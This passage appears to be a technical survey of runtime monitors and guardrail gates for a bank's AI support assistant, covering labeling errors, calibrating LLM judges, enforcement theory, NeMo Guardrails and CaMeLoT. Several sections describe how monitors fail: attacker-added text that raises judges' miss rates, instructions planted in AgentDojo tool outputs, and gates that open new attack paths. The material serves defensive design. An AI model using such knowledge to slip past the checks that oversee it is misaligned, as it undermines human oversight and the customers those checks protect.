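Rules that check only whether something occurs, such as R2 and R7, are the most robust to labeling mistakes. Kauffman and colleagues count 37.2% of the rules about whole traces in the pattern collection by Dwyer and colleagues as this type. One of their theorems states that only such rules give the same verdict when events are swapped, but R4 appears to be a counterexample, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Kauffman and colleagues also ignore delays. A swap can make the correct verdict arrive one event late, which is harmless in a log audit but too late for a gate.

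The last column follows from a short argument. If one chat leads to a given verdict and another of the same length doesn't, we can turn the second into the first by changing one event at a time, and at some step a single change produces the verdict. A monitor that receives the resulting chat cannot distinguish a genuine event from a labeling error at that position. So a single possible error makes the verdict untrustworthy, and guaranteeing at most one error per chat would not help. Kauffman and colleagues prove more generally that a verdict survives any number of faults of one kind if it survives a single one.

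One way around this result is to describe the possible faults more narrowly, which Kauffman and colleagues recommend when engineers know their channel. If "verified" and "logout" come from the login system, and the labeler sometimes misses a balance but never reports one that isn't there, a "violated" verdict is trustworthy for R1 again.

The bank can also change the test to allow for wrong labels. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) proves that if at most *l* events carry wrong labels, then *k* + *l* reports of a fact guarantee *k* true occurrences, and no weaker test does. If at most one label per chat is wrong, two reported disclosures prove that the assistant has said at least once that it is an AI. For R2, however, a chat with no reported card number may still contain one.

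Comparing two records with different faults can show that some of their reports are correct. Suppose the login system's log may swap one pair of neighbouring events, while the labeler keeps the order but may mislabel one event. If both report an identity check, a logout and a balance in that order, and no event is more than one of these, a theorem by Ferguson and colleagues guarantees that the first two reports are correct, though the third could still be wrong.

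Knowledge of the system can also help a monitor compensate for labeling mistakes. Bollig lets a monitor with a partial view give a final verdict only if that verdict holds for every execution compatible with its observations. If the bank's lookup program rejects all unverified sessions, a successful lookup rules out every execution without an identity check, so the monitor can infer the check even if the labeler missed it.

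All these methods need a firm limit on what can go wrong. Classifiers and language models have error rates but no such limit, so any guarantee about them has to be probabilistic.

### Fewer misses cost more false alarms

A labeler of this kind typically gives each reply a score, and the gate blocks every reply whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. Suppose the bank's judge checks replies to unverified customers and can distinguish only three kinds of reply.

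| What the judge sees | Share of violating replies | Share of harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| A balance stated outright | 90% | 1% |
| A hint at a balance | 8% | 9% |
| No sign of a balance | 2% | 90% |

If the gate blocks only the first kind, it misses 10% of violations and blocks 1% of harmless replies. If it also blocks hints, it misses 2% of violations and blocks 10% of harmless replies. To miss only 1%, it must also block a random half of the unremarkable replies, which raises the share of harmless replies blocked to 55%.

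No cleverer rule can improve on these numbers. Shawn Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to guardrails. The best rule ranks observations by how much more likely they are under a violation than under harmless behaviour, then blocks from the top until the miss rate is low enough. Any other rule with the same miss rate blocks at least as many harmless replies. This limit applies to every prompt, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information.

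To do better, the judge needs more information and has to use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. When given the source of the instruction, a judge with seven billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with three billion parameters scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion scored 50%, no better than chance even with the source.

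How much a second judge helps depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge misses 2% of violations and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless replies, and the gate blocks a reply if either judge objects. If their errors are independent, the gate misses 0.04% of violations. If their errors can be dependent in any way, Ray's bounds put the miss rate between 0% and 2% and the false alarm rate between 5% and 10%. Two language models trained on similar text probably make many of the same mistakes, so the bank should measure the error rates of the two judges working together.

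### Small error rates over many replies

A miss rate of 2% sounds good, but it applies to each violation separately. If an episode contains *H* violating steps and the judge misses each with probability *m*, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*H*.

With *m* = 0.02 and *H* = 20, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. To bring it down to 5%, the bank would need a miss rate of about 0.26%.

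The formula assumes that misses at different steps are independent, which may not be true in a real chat. If the assistant phrases all 20 violations the same way and the judge either recognises that phrasing or doesn't, the misses occur together and the chance of at least one miss is only 2%. If no two misses ever occur in the same episode, the chance is 40%. From the miss rate alone, we can therefore conclude only that the chance is between 2% and 40%.

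Twenty violations are also a lot for one support chat. If each step independently has only a 10% chance of being a violation, Ray's more general formula replaces *m* with 0.1 × *m*, and the risk over 20 steps falls to about 4%.

For R1, the bank has to count the labeler's errors over the whole chat, because any message could be falsely labeled "verified". If the labeler makes this error on 0.5% of messages, independently, it will make it at least once in about 22% of chats with 50 messages. After a false "verified", the gate can release every balance even if the judge of replies makes no mistakes.

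### A certificate from labelled violations

The bank doesn't know its judge's true miss rate, only how the judge scores a sample. Conformal calibration turns such a sample into a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution of scores. *What Can Be Enforced?* uses the following version.

1. Choose the acceptable chance δ that an episode contains a missed violation, and divide it by the number of steps *H*. A 5% target over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step.
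2. Collect *n* labelled violations and let the judge score them.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by δ/*H* and round down to get a whole number *k*.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*th lowest of the *n* scores, and block everything that scores at least that much. If *k* is zero, block everything.

The certificate rests on a symmetry argument. Suppose the next real violation is exchangeable with the *n* in the sample, meaning that swapping any of them would not change the probabilities. Then its score is equally likely to take any rank among all *n* + 1. The chance that it falls below the *k*th lowest sample score is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most δ/*H*. Summing over *H* steps gives at most δ. This bound holds however the steps depend on each other, so the certificate, unlike the 33% figure, doesn't require independent misses.

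The gate can allow replies only if *k* is at least 1, so *n* + 1 must be at least *H*/δ. For a 5% target, that means 399 labelled violations over 20 steps, or 19 for a single step. With exactly 399, the gate allows only replies that score lower than every labelled violation, so one violation with an unusually low score can make it block nearly everything.

A bank is unlikely to have 399 real breaches of R2 on file, so it will probably have to write most of its examples itself. Exchangeability then becomes doubtful, because invented breaches may be easier to recognise than real ones. Violations can also change in form when the bank adopts a new version of the assistant, or when the assistant reacts to being blocked by the gate. Error rates vary with the material. Ray found that the guard model Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of violations in a small hand-made collection and 46% in AgentDojo, with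 false-alarm rates of 9% and 10% respectively.

The certificate also limits only the average risk over possible calibration samples, so a bank with an unlucky sample may have a risk above 5%. It does not limit false alarms, so a gate that blocks everything can be certified.

Ray describes a second version that treats a whole episode as one example, which avoids dividing by *H*. A 5% target then needs only 19 recorded chats, provided that whole chats are exchangeable with future ones. This suits R1 better, because one false "verified" causes several misses in the same session, and the first version counts each of them separately. But the target now applies to all chats, so if fewer than 5% of them would contain a violation without any gate, a gate that allows everything meets it. The bank would then have to choose a much stricter target, which again requires more data.

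### Twenty-three judges that blocked everything

Ray calibrated 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated guard models, on instructions from AgentDojo. The 97 user tasks served as harmless examples and the 35 attacker goals as violations. The judges saw only the text of each instruction, not the surrounding conversation. Ray repeatedly split the examples in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. With a 5% target for a single step, all 23 gates blocked everything.

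The sample size completely explains this poor result. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18. With 18, the calculation gives 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so the procedure has to block everything regardless of the scores, and even a perfect judge would have failed. Ray acknowledges the cause, and a separate test on 60 hand-labelled actions confirms it. In that test, a judge that ranked violations above harmless actions almost perfectly also blocked everything at 5%, but blocked only 4% of harmless actions at 10%.

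Calibrating on all 35 violations would have given 36 × 0.05 = 1.8, which rounds down to 1, so the threshold would have been the lowest of the 35 scores. Some gates might have allowed a useful share of harmless instructions, but no violations would have remained to test those gates.

We can learn more about the judges from the results at looser targets. At 10%, half the sample is enough to set a threshold, and the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. The small sample partly explains this high blocking rate, because the lowest of 17 or 18 scores sets the threshold, but the judge also gave most harmless instructions a score at least that high. At 20%, the judge missed 13.8% of violations, with an upper confidence bound of 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that it met the target.

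Part of the difficulty is missing information. Ray notes that several low-scoring attacker goals contain nothing that reveals where they came from, and more calibration data would not change that. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a bank with a few hundred labelled violations and a judge that sees the relevant context could not meet a 5% target.

### When someone tampers with what the labeler sees

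Exchangeability fails outright if an attacker can change the text that the judge reads. The attacker can leave the forbidden action as it is and add text that makes it look harmless. Violations disguised this way no longer resemble those in the calibration sample, so the certificate no longer applies.

To measure the effect, Ray added one short piece of text to all 35 AgentDojo violations and kept the threshold fixed. The miss rate rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. The test shows how far a small change to the input can move the scores, but because the threshold was not calibrated, it does not show that every certified gate would fail by that much.

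A bank can restore the guarantee if it knows the margin η, which is the most that an attacker with a limited amount of added text can raise the miss rate per step, at any threshold. Without an adjustment, the bound on the risk per episode grows from δ to δ + *H*η, so the bank calibrates to the stricter target δ/*H* − η. With a 5% target per episode, 20 steps and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, the target per step falls from 0.25% to 0.20%, and the minimum number of labelled violations rises from 399 to 499. The gate will usually block more harmless replies as well.

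This works only if the margin is smaller than δ/*H*, here 0.25 percentage points. The increases that Ray measured for the eight judges were at least 80 times as large. The certificate also requires proof that no permitted attack causes an increase larger than the margin, and testing attacks gives only a lower bound on the margin. Nobody is likely to have such a proof for a judge that is itself a large language model.

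Limiting what the attacker can influence is more promising. Exact checks on the login status or on a running total of payments do not use the judge, so disguised text cannot affect them. For R1, the labeler then only has to decide whether the candidate reply states a balance. If it reads only that reply, nothing the customer has typed can influence it directly, but it will miss the balance in "Yes, that's right", sent in answer to "Do I have 412 euros left?"

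## What a monitor can enforce by blocking, holding, rewriting or adding messages

At position 14 of the example chat, the monitor for R1 detects that the candidate reply would state a balance after the logout. This result protects no one unless the bank's software acts on it. The software can end the chat, drop the reply, hold it back, change it or send a message of its own. Even if every label is correct, as we again assume, the rules the bank can enforce depend on which of these actions its software can take.

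*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes three uses of a monitor. In runtime verification, the monitor only reports. In runtime adaptation, it may let a violation happen and then change the system to limit the damage, as when the bank closes a session after a stranger has read a balance. In runtime enforcement, it stands between the system and the outside world and changes events before they take effect.

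### Ending the chat

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors with a single power, which is to end a run that is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most protections in operating systems work this way. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- The monitor judges each run by the events of that run alone, so the rule has to be one that a single run can obey or break.
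- The monitor has no information about the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor must stop it even if a later event could repair the damage, because the run might end before that event.
- The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many events.

Together, these conditions define a safety property, meaning that every violation appears in a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. R1 to R4 meet the conditions, but R5 fails because a reference number could still come after any finite prefix.

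Ending the chat is a harsh way to enforce R1, since the customer may only need to log in again. Schneider notes that a monitor that replaces the forbidden step with an acceptable one faces essentially the same limit on which rules it can enforce. The bank can therefore replace the step instead of ending the chat and still enforce the same rules.

A monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces every weaker rule that follows from it. The bank can use this for R7, which requires the assistant to say at some point that it is an AI. R7 is not a safety property, but "the assistant says in its first reply that it is an AI" is one, and every chat with at least one reply that obeys this stricter rule also obeys R7. However, the monitor also interferes with chats in which the assistant would have waited until its second reply to say this.

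### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), require an enforcement mechanism to be sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys the rule.

Soundness and transparency are each easy to achieve alone. A gate that blocks every reply is sound for R1 to R4, and one that releases every reply is transparent for any rule. The monitor that requires disclosure in the first reply is sound for R7 in every chat with a reply, but it is not transparent.

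Ligatti and colleagues prove that program monitors in their model can enforce every computable safety property except the one that forbids every run, including the empty run. Even a monitor that blocks everything cannot enforce that property, because the result is still the empty run.

The designer has some freedom in defining "preserves the meaning" and may declare two different runs equivalent as long as no rule distinguishes between them. A bank might treat a reply that arrives two seconds late as equivalent to the same reply on time. It cannot do so if one of its rules sets a deadline in minutes, because those two seconds could decide whether the chat obeys that rule.

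### Holding a promise until its confirmation arrives

Ligatti and colleagues showed that monitors with more powers can enforce more than safety properties. Their edit automata can suppress an event that the monitored program attempts and insert events on its behalf. A monitor can hold an event back by suppressing it and inserting it later.

Suppose the bank adds the rule that every promise of a refund must be followed by a confirmation that the payment system has booked it. This rule is not a safety property, because the confirmation can still come after any promise. An edit automaton can enforce it.

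1. When the assistant writes a promise, the monitor keeps it in a buffer.
2. It adds all later replies to the buffer, because releasing them earlier would change the order.
3. When the confirmation arrives, the monitor releases the whole buffer, ending with the confirmation.
4. If no confirmation ever arrives, the customer never receives the promise.

Each time the monitor finishes releasing a buffer, everything the customer has received so far obeys the rule. If the assistant's own sequence obeys the rule, the customer eventually receives all of it in the right order. The monitor is therefore sound and transparent, as long as a delay does not count as a change.

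The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run obeys such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, so the monitor always reaches another point where it can empty the buffer. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

The promise rule belongs to this class only if one confirmation can cover all earlier promises. Suppose each promise needs its own confirmation, and the assistant always makes the next promise just before the previous one is confirmed. Every promise is eventually confirmed, so the run obeys the rule. But at least one promise is always unconfirmed, so the monitor never releases anything after the first promise.

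A further problem is that the next event in a chat depends on what the customer has read, whereas the edit automata model assumes that the program's actions are the same whatever the monitor lets out. A confirmation that comes as a booking notice from the payment system can arrive while the promise is in the buffer. But if the confirmation has to be the customer's own "Yes, please pay it into that account", it will never arrive, because she has not seen the promise. Meanwhile she gets no replies and probably leaves.

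Edit automata also let a designer enforce some rules in ways that defeat their purpose. If the monitor may suppress any event, it can enforce R5 by holding the customer's complaint until a reference number exists. A complaint that never gets a number then never enters the output trace, so the trace obeys R5 even though the customer still has no number.

Cassar objects that an edit automaton states both the rule and the way to enforce it, so its designer has to work out every point where the monitor should suppress or insert something. Cassar instead generates the monitor from a logical formula. For a class of safety formulas, the generated monitors only suppress events, and Cassar proves that they are sound and transparent. The bank would then not have to design an automaton for R1 by hand, but it would still have to decide what the customer should receive when a reply is suppressed.

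### Gates that must decide at once

Many systems cannot hold a message for long, and nobody can recall a reply after the customer has read it. A correction may repair the harm of quoting a wrong interest rate, but it cannot undo revealing a customer's balance to a stranger. *What Can Be Enforced?* therefore studies gates that control irreversible actions. The gate must immediately allow, block or replace each proposed action, and blocking has no outside effect. It bases each decision on the actions already released, the current proposal and a fixed set of reliable facts, such as the login status.

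Its notion of transparency is stricter than the one for edit automata. If the proposed sequence obeys the rule, the messages sent so far must equal the messages the assistant has proposed so far at every step, so the gate can't hold a message and send it later.

Under these conditions, a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property that allows at least one trace and the gate can recognise the rule's bad prefixes. The "if" direction holds because the gate can run a monitor and block exactly those messages that would complete a bad prefix. This is sound because no bad prefix goes out, and transparent because a sequence that obeys the rule contains no such message.

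The promise rule illustrates the other direction. Suppose some gate enforced it, and the assistant promises a refund and then makes small talk forever.

1. At every step, the conversation so far could still obey the rule, because a confirmation could come next.
2. If the assistant were in fact going to send that confirmation, transparency would require the gate to release the current message unchanged.
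3. The gate has the same history and the same proposal whether or not the confirmation will come, so it must release the message in both cases.
4. It therefore releases the promise and all the small talk. The customer never gets a confirmation, and the gate is not sound.

The same argument applies to every rule that some trace can break without producing a bad prefix. Randomising the gate's decisions doesn't help, because transparency would still require the gate to release each message of that trace with probability one, so it would release the whole violating trace with probability one.

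In Ray's payment example, an edit automaton can enforce "every payment is followed by a confirmation" by holding the payment, while a gate must either release a payment that it cannot take back or block one that would have been confirmed. The two results are compatible because they assume different things about whether an action can wait.

A bank that can't wait can often have its software book the refund first and then allow the assistant to promise it. The rule becomes *always (promise → once booked)*, which is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it immediately. It also means the customer never reads a promise of a refund that the payment system later rejects.

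### Replacing a blocked reply

Substitution can make enforcement less annoying, though it does not let a gate enforce any additional rules. For R2, the gate can mask twelve of the card number's digits and release the rest of the answer. For R1, it can ask for the passcode. Ray requires the substitute itself to keep the conversation free of bad prefixes.

Suppose the gate for R3 blocks a reply that mentions the customer's phone number and instead sends "I can't discuss your phone number because you withdrew consent." This substitute also breaks R3 because it mentions the phone number. Similarly, the gate for R1 might send "Please enter the code we sent to your phone number," which is a sensible request under R1 but violates R3.

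Schneider points out that monitors which only end runs can be run one after another to enforce all their rules. Monitors that rewrite text need more care, because one monitor's correction can break a rule that an earlier monitor has already checked. The simplest remedy is to run every monitor again on the rewritten text. This could go on forever if two monitors keep undoing each other's changes, so the bank should limit the number of attempts and send nothing if they all fail.

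Handing the chat to a human employee is another form of substitution. The guarantee holds only if the employee's messages also obey the rules. Ray proves nothing about employees who make mistakes, so all employee messages should pass through the same gate.

### Streaming a reply before the check is complete

When a system streams a reply, sending each chunk is a separate action that cannot be undone. By default, NVIDIA's streaming output rail sends each chunk of 200 tokens before checking it. A chunk that size is about 150 English words, enough to include a balance, a card number and an address, so the rail cannot enforce R2 with this default.

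Checking each chunk before sending it prevents the leak but delays the reply. If a check takes half a second, the customer waits about half a second longer for the first chunk. With smaller chunks, the first words would reach the customer sooner because the model produces each chunk faster. But smaller chunks require more checks, and each check covers less text unless the software also supplies the earlier chunks.

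Some rules apply to whole replies, so even a perfect check of each chunk comes too early to enforce them. Suppose every reply that recommends an investment must also contain a risk warning. The recommendation comes in the first chunk, and the warning may come in the last. A gate that holds the complete reply can check for both. A gate that streams has the same problem as with the promise and its confirmation, because it can't block the recommendation without interfering with replies that would have included the warning.

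Here, however, the bank's software controls the end of the reply. If the model stops without giving a warning, the gate can add one before marking the reply as finished. This works for a standard sentence about risk, but not for a rule that the recommendation must suit the customer's income, because adding a sentence can't make an unsuitable recommendation suitable.

### Events that the monitor can only observe

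A gate controls the assistant's replies, but it cannot stop a customer from logging out, complaining or closing the window. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. Roughly, a rule is enforceable in their setting if every violation is completed by an action the mechanism could have prevented.

R1 meets this condition because only a reply that states a balance can complete a violation. The gate does not control R1's other two propositions, the identity check and the logout, which depend on the customer. The rule "No customer types a full card number into the chat" does not meet the condition, so the bank cannot enforce it. The bank can instead enforce "the model never receives a full card number", because an input rail can hide the number from the model.

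Nobody can block the passing of time either, and this separates the two versions of R6. Suppose R6 counts replies, a complaint is open, and the assistant has already sent two replies without a reference number. If the third candidate also lacks one, the gate blocks it. A polite substitute such as "One moment, please" would itself be the third reply, so the gate has to send nothing or supply a number. It can send nothing indefinitely without violating R6. The gate is then sound and transparent, but the customer gets no reply.

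Suppose R6 instead requires the assistant to give a number within ten minutes. Schneider counts a maximum waiting time as a safety property, because a wait that exceeds the limit is a bad prefix that nothing can repair. But the violation occurs when the tenth minute ends, and a monitor cannot delay that moment by blocking replies or by holding back other messages until the assistant produces a number.

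The monitor therefore has to insert a real reference number itself. The model could write a number in the right format, and a labeler that checks only the format would accept it, but the customer would have no valid number to quote when she calls the bank. To get a real one, the monitor needs access to the complaints system. If that system can take twenty seconds to open a case, the monitor should request the number no later than nine minutes and forty seconds after the complaint. If the system is down, no monitor can enforce the rule.

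The closing event causes the same problem for R5 and R7, because a customer can leave at any time. The table shows which event completes a violation of each rule and what the bank's software can do about it.

| Rule | Event that completes a violation | What enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A reply states a balance | Block the reply or ask for the passcode |
| R2 | A reply contains a full card number | Mask the number |
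| R3 | A reply mentions the withdrawn item | Remove the item, without naming it in the replacement |
| R4 | A promise takes the total above 200 euros | Block the promise |
| R5, with a closing event | The session closes while a complaint is open | Open a case and send its number as soon as the complaint arrives |
| R6, in replies | The third reply goes out without a number | Stay silent or add a real number |
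| R6, in minutes | The time runs out | Add a real number in time |
| R7, with a closing event | The session closes without a disclosure | Add the disclosure to the first reply |

Even these measures leave a gap for R5 and R7. A customer who complains and immediately closes the window doesn't get the number in the chat, and one who leaves before the first reply never sees the disclosure. The bank could close the gap in R7 by displaying the disclosure before the customer can type, but for R5 it would have to send the number outside the chat.

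### Acting before a violation is certain

A gate intervenes only when the next message would complete a bad prefix. By then, the only options may be silence or an awkward substitute. Predictive monitors estimate how likely a violation is to occur soon and intervene while the assistant can still do something useful.

Alamdari and colleagues estimate this risk by sampling. Before the model acts, their extended version of TRAC lets it generate several possible continuations. The monitor runs over each one, and the share that contains a violation is the estimated risk. If the risk reaches a threshold, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

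- It generates five candidate outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It translates the residue, meaning the part of the rule that the rest of the run still has to satisfy, into English and adds it to the prompt with a request to double-check.
- It takes the next output from a second copy of the model, which has instructions to obey the rules but no instructions to complete the task.

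They tested these methods in the same three text environments as their auditing methods, with each method looking three steps ahead and running 40 times per environment. The agents already had the rules in their prompts at every step. At least one method reduced the rate of violations for every combination of model and environment, without a significant loss in task performance. This is encouraging, but one of three methods may come out ahead by luck, and the bank has to choose its method before it knows the result.

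None of these methods is strictly a gate. If all five candidates break a rule, the first method still sends one. The sampling also assumes that no new input arrives during the predicted steps. That suits an agent working through a task better than a support chat, where the customer usually writes between replies. To look three replies ahead, the bank would have to simulate what the customer might write.

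The monitor in *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain learned from recorded runs instead of generating continuations during a run. The chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts chosen by an expert, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. The monitor looks up the current state, calculates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold.

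The small automaton for R6 can serve as such a chain. Suppose each reply to an open complaint has a 60% chance of containing a reference number, regardless of what happened before.

| State of the complaint | Chance of missing the deadline |
|---|---|
| Open, no replies yet | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% |
| Open, one reply without a number | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |
| Open, two replies without a number | 40% |

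A monitor that intervenes when the risk reaches 10% would remind the assistant after the first reply without a number, when the assistant still has two chances. A gate would do nothing until the third reply. The monitor has to calculate the risk only up to the end of this complaint or the session, because in an endless chat with new complaints, the chance of missing some deadline would approach 100% and the monitor would intervene all the time.

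Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on household agents and self-driving cars. When the monitor responded by prompting the household agents again, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37%, and the agents completed 80.4% as many tasks as they did without a monitor. When it halted them instead, unsafe behaviour fell by 93.60%, but they completed even fewer tasks. With the cars, the longest warning before a violation was 15.84 seconds at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and 38.66 seconds at stricter thresholds. Typical warnings may be much shorter. The monitor's calculation took less than 50 milliseconds for the household agents and about 100 milliseconds for the cars.

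The chain predicts the next state from the current one alone, so the expert has to include every relevant fact about the past in each state. If the bank's states left out the login bit, the chain would give the same risk for R1 before and after a logout. The probabilities also come from old runs, and a new version of the assistant may behave differently.

As Ray notes about this system, predicting violations does not let a gate enforce any new rules. It also makes the gate less transparent, because the gate interferes with some runs that would have stayed safe. For the bank, an unnecessary reminder to include a reference number does little harm, but halting the chat on suspicion alone does a lot. A sensible design would respond to predicted violations with reminders and block a message only when it would complete a violation.

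### What happens after a block

After the gate blocks a message, the assistant continues, and its next attempt may be better or worse. Suppose the gate stops "You have 412 euros left." One assistant might then ask for the passcode, while another might write "It's a little over four hundred." The two assistants' logs could be identical when recorded without a gate, so the bank cannot tell from those logs which assistant it has.

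*What Can Be Enforced?* uses two artificial systems to prove that error rates measured on recorded chats don't determine how many harmless replies a gate will block in use. The systems behave identically without a gate, and the judge gives every proposal the same score in both. After a block, the first system always proposes something harmless, while the second may propose a new violation. To eliminate all risk, the gate has to block once in the first system and twice in the second.

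A second calculation in the same work shows that a gate can block fewer harmless proposals if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. A risky proposal gets a high score 40% of the time and a low score otherwise. If the gate blocks it, the system makes a second attempt. The judge always gives the second attempt the same low score, but that attempt is a violation in 60% of cases after a blocked high score and in only 2% after a blocked low score. At a permitted risk of 5% per episode, the best gate with full memory blocks an average of 0.551 harmless proposals. A gate that uses only the current score and the attempt number blocks 0.863, and one with the same threshold for both attempts blocks 1.137.

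The gate theorem lets the gate ignore blocked messages, because they have no outside effect and cannot break a rule. But when the judge makes mistakes, a blocked message is still useful evidence about what the assistant is trying to do, so the bank should keep a record of it, separate from the record of what the customer has received.

Ray also measured how gates affect a running agent. A seven-billion-parameter model carried out tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, which plants instructions in tool outputs. A second model scored each tool call, and the gate dropped calls with high scores. Each condition had 949 episodes.

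| Condition | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Judge with seven billion parameters, high threshold | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Judge with three billion parameters, lower threshold | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The gate that blocked most calls prevented nearly all attacks, but in the 560 office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's reduction from 45 to 30 attacks was not statistically significant. The comparison does not show that smaller judges are better, because the thresholds differed too.

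Total counts of successful attacks don't show which attacks succeeded only with a gate. Ray repeated the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had succeeded, and compared each episode's outcome with and without a gate. For the heavy gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22, so it appears to have caused about three-quarters as many successful attacks as it prevented. According to Ray, this happens because a blocked call sends the agent down a different path, on which another attack succeeds.

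This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not quite prove it. Without a gate, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the original run and 38 in the repetition, so some of the 5 and the 22 attacks may be due to variation between runs. Comparing two runs without a gate, episode by episode, would show how many. The heavy gate's advantage is too large to be due to this variation, but the bank should not assume that a gate that blocks a few calls will prevent at least a few attacks.

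### Checking duties on a plan before it runs

Gates fail on open-ended duties because they have no information about what the assistant will do next. *CaMeLoT* solves this problem for agents that write down their plan before they act. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against instructions hidden in data. In CaMeL, one language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The program can call a second model, which has no access to tools, to extract information from untrusted text.

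Before the program runs, CaMeLoT turns it into a finite machine whose states are the program's steps. Each state records which tools the agent has called so far and whether untrusted text has influenced their inputs. A model checker then examines every path through the machine. One rule requires the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it creates. This duty is open-ended, like R5, but here the checker can find a violation because the plan shows any path that ends without either step. The checker returns that path, and the first model uses it to repair the plan.

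In a test with seven rules for a team that handles security alerts, CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the result confirms what CaMeLoT can express but is weak evidence of how often it would help. On the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, both systems accepted and completed 42, both blocked 17, and both accepted but failed to complete 22. Only one of the two completed the task in the other 16, mostly because CaMeL also checks facts that become known only during the run, such as who may read a file.

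The method requires a plan that exists before the first action and is written in a restricted programming language that the checker can analyse. The duty must concern steps that the agent itself can take. Loops can cause false alarms because CaMeLoT does not track how often they repeat, so it may reject a plan because of a path that the program would never follow.

The check also covers only the calls in a plan, so a plan that calls the tool for resolving a ticket passes even if the tool later returns an error. CaMeL may also accept the step that opens a ticket and then block the step that resolves it, because of a fact that was unknown when the checker examined the plan. The ticket then stays open even though the plan passed the check.

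A support chat as a whole has no such plan, but the bank can write one for handling a single complaint: open a case, get the case number, and send it to the customer. A checker can confirm that every path through this short program ends with either sending the number or transferring the customer to an employee. The program can start whenever the labeler reports a complaint, and the assistant can still talk about anything else while it runs.

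## What dialogue rails in Colang can express

Colang makes it easy to write a program that opens a case for each complaint and sends the case number while the assistant talks about other things. Colang is the rule language of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for controlling chat models. A Colang script consists of flows, which are patterns of messages and other events. A program called the runtime executes the flows during the chat.

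*NeMo Guardrails* (2023) introduced the toolkit, which acts as a proxy between the user and the model. The paper distinguished topical rails, which control the dialogue, from execution rails, which call the developer's code, including safety checks. NVIDIA now sorts rails by the stage at which they run, such as input, dialog and output. Colang has two versions with different syntax. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Guide*, Colang 1.0 is the default and Colang 2 is still in beta as of 2026.

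### How Colang 1.0 turns a message into a reply

A Colang 1.0 developer lists example wordings for each intent, then writes flows about intents instead of wordings. An intent, also called a canonical form, is a short standard phrase for what a message means, so it works like a proposition. The bank might write this:

```
define user ask balance
  "What is my balance?"
  "How much money do I have?"

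define flow answer balance
  user ask balance
  do check user authentication
  bot state balance
```

The `do` line calls another flow, which asks the customer to identify herself if she has not yet. NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* puts the same check before a greeting.

NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes three stages in the processing of a message:

1. The runtime finds the intent. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, it looks up similar example wordings and then, depending on the settings, takes the closest match or asks the model for the intent.
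2. It decides on the next step. If a flow matches the chat so far, the flow determines the step. Otherwise the runtime can ask the model, and *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that it shows the model the most similar flows as examples.
3. It produces the reply, using a fixed text if the script defines one and a text written by the model if not.

The flow above implements R1 only for messages that the runtime recognises as `ask balance`. If the customer asks, "Could I pay for a 400-euro sofa today?", the model may generate an intent that is not in the script, since NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* notes that the assistant is not limited to the predefined list. In that case, no flow matches, the authentication check never runs, and the model writes the answer itself. The answer may reveal the balance if the model has access to it.

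### Parallel flows and their conflicts

In Colang 2, the runtime runs the statements in a flow one at a time. The `match` statement pauses the flow until a certain event arrives. NVIDIA's *Event Generation & Matching* specifies that the event must have the name and all the values listed in the statement, so `match Refund(amount=60)` ignores a refund of 120 euros. The `send` statement creates an event. A flow can `start` another flow and carry on, or `await` it and pause until it finishes. The `activate` statement starts a flow and restarts it each time it ends.

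All flows in Colang 1.0 are active by default, but according to NVIDIA's *What's Changed*, developers have to activate flows in Colang 2. A tracking flow in Colang 2 therefore does nothing until a developer activates it.

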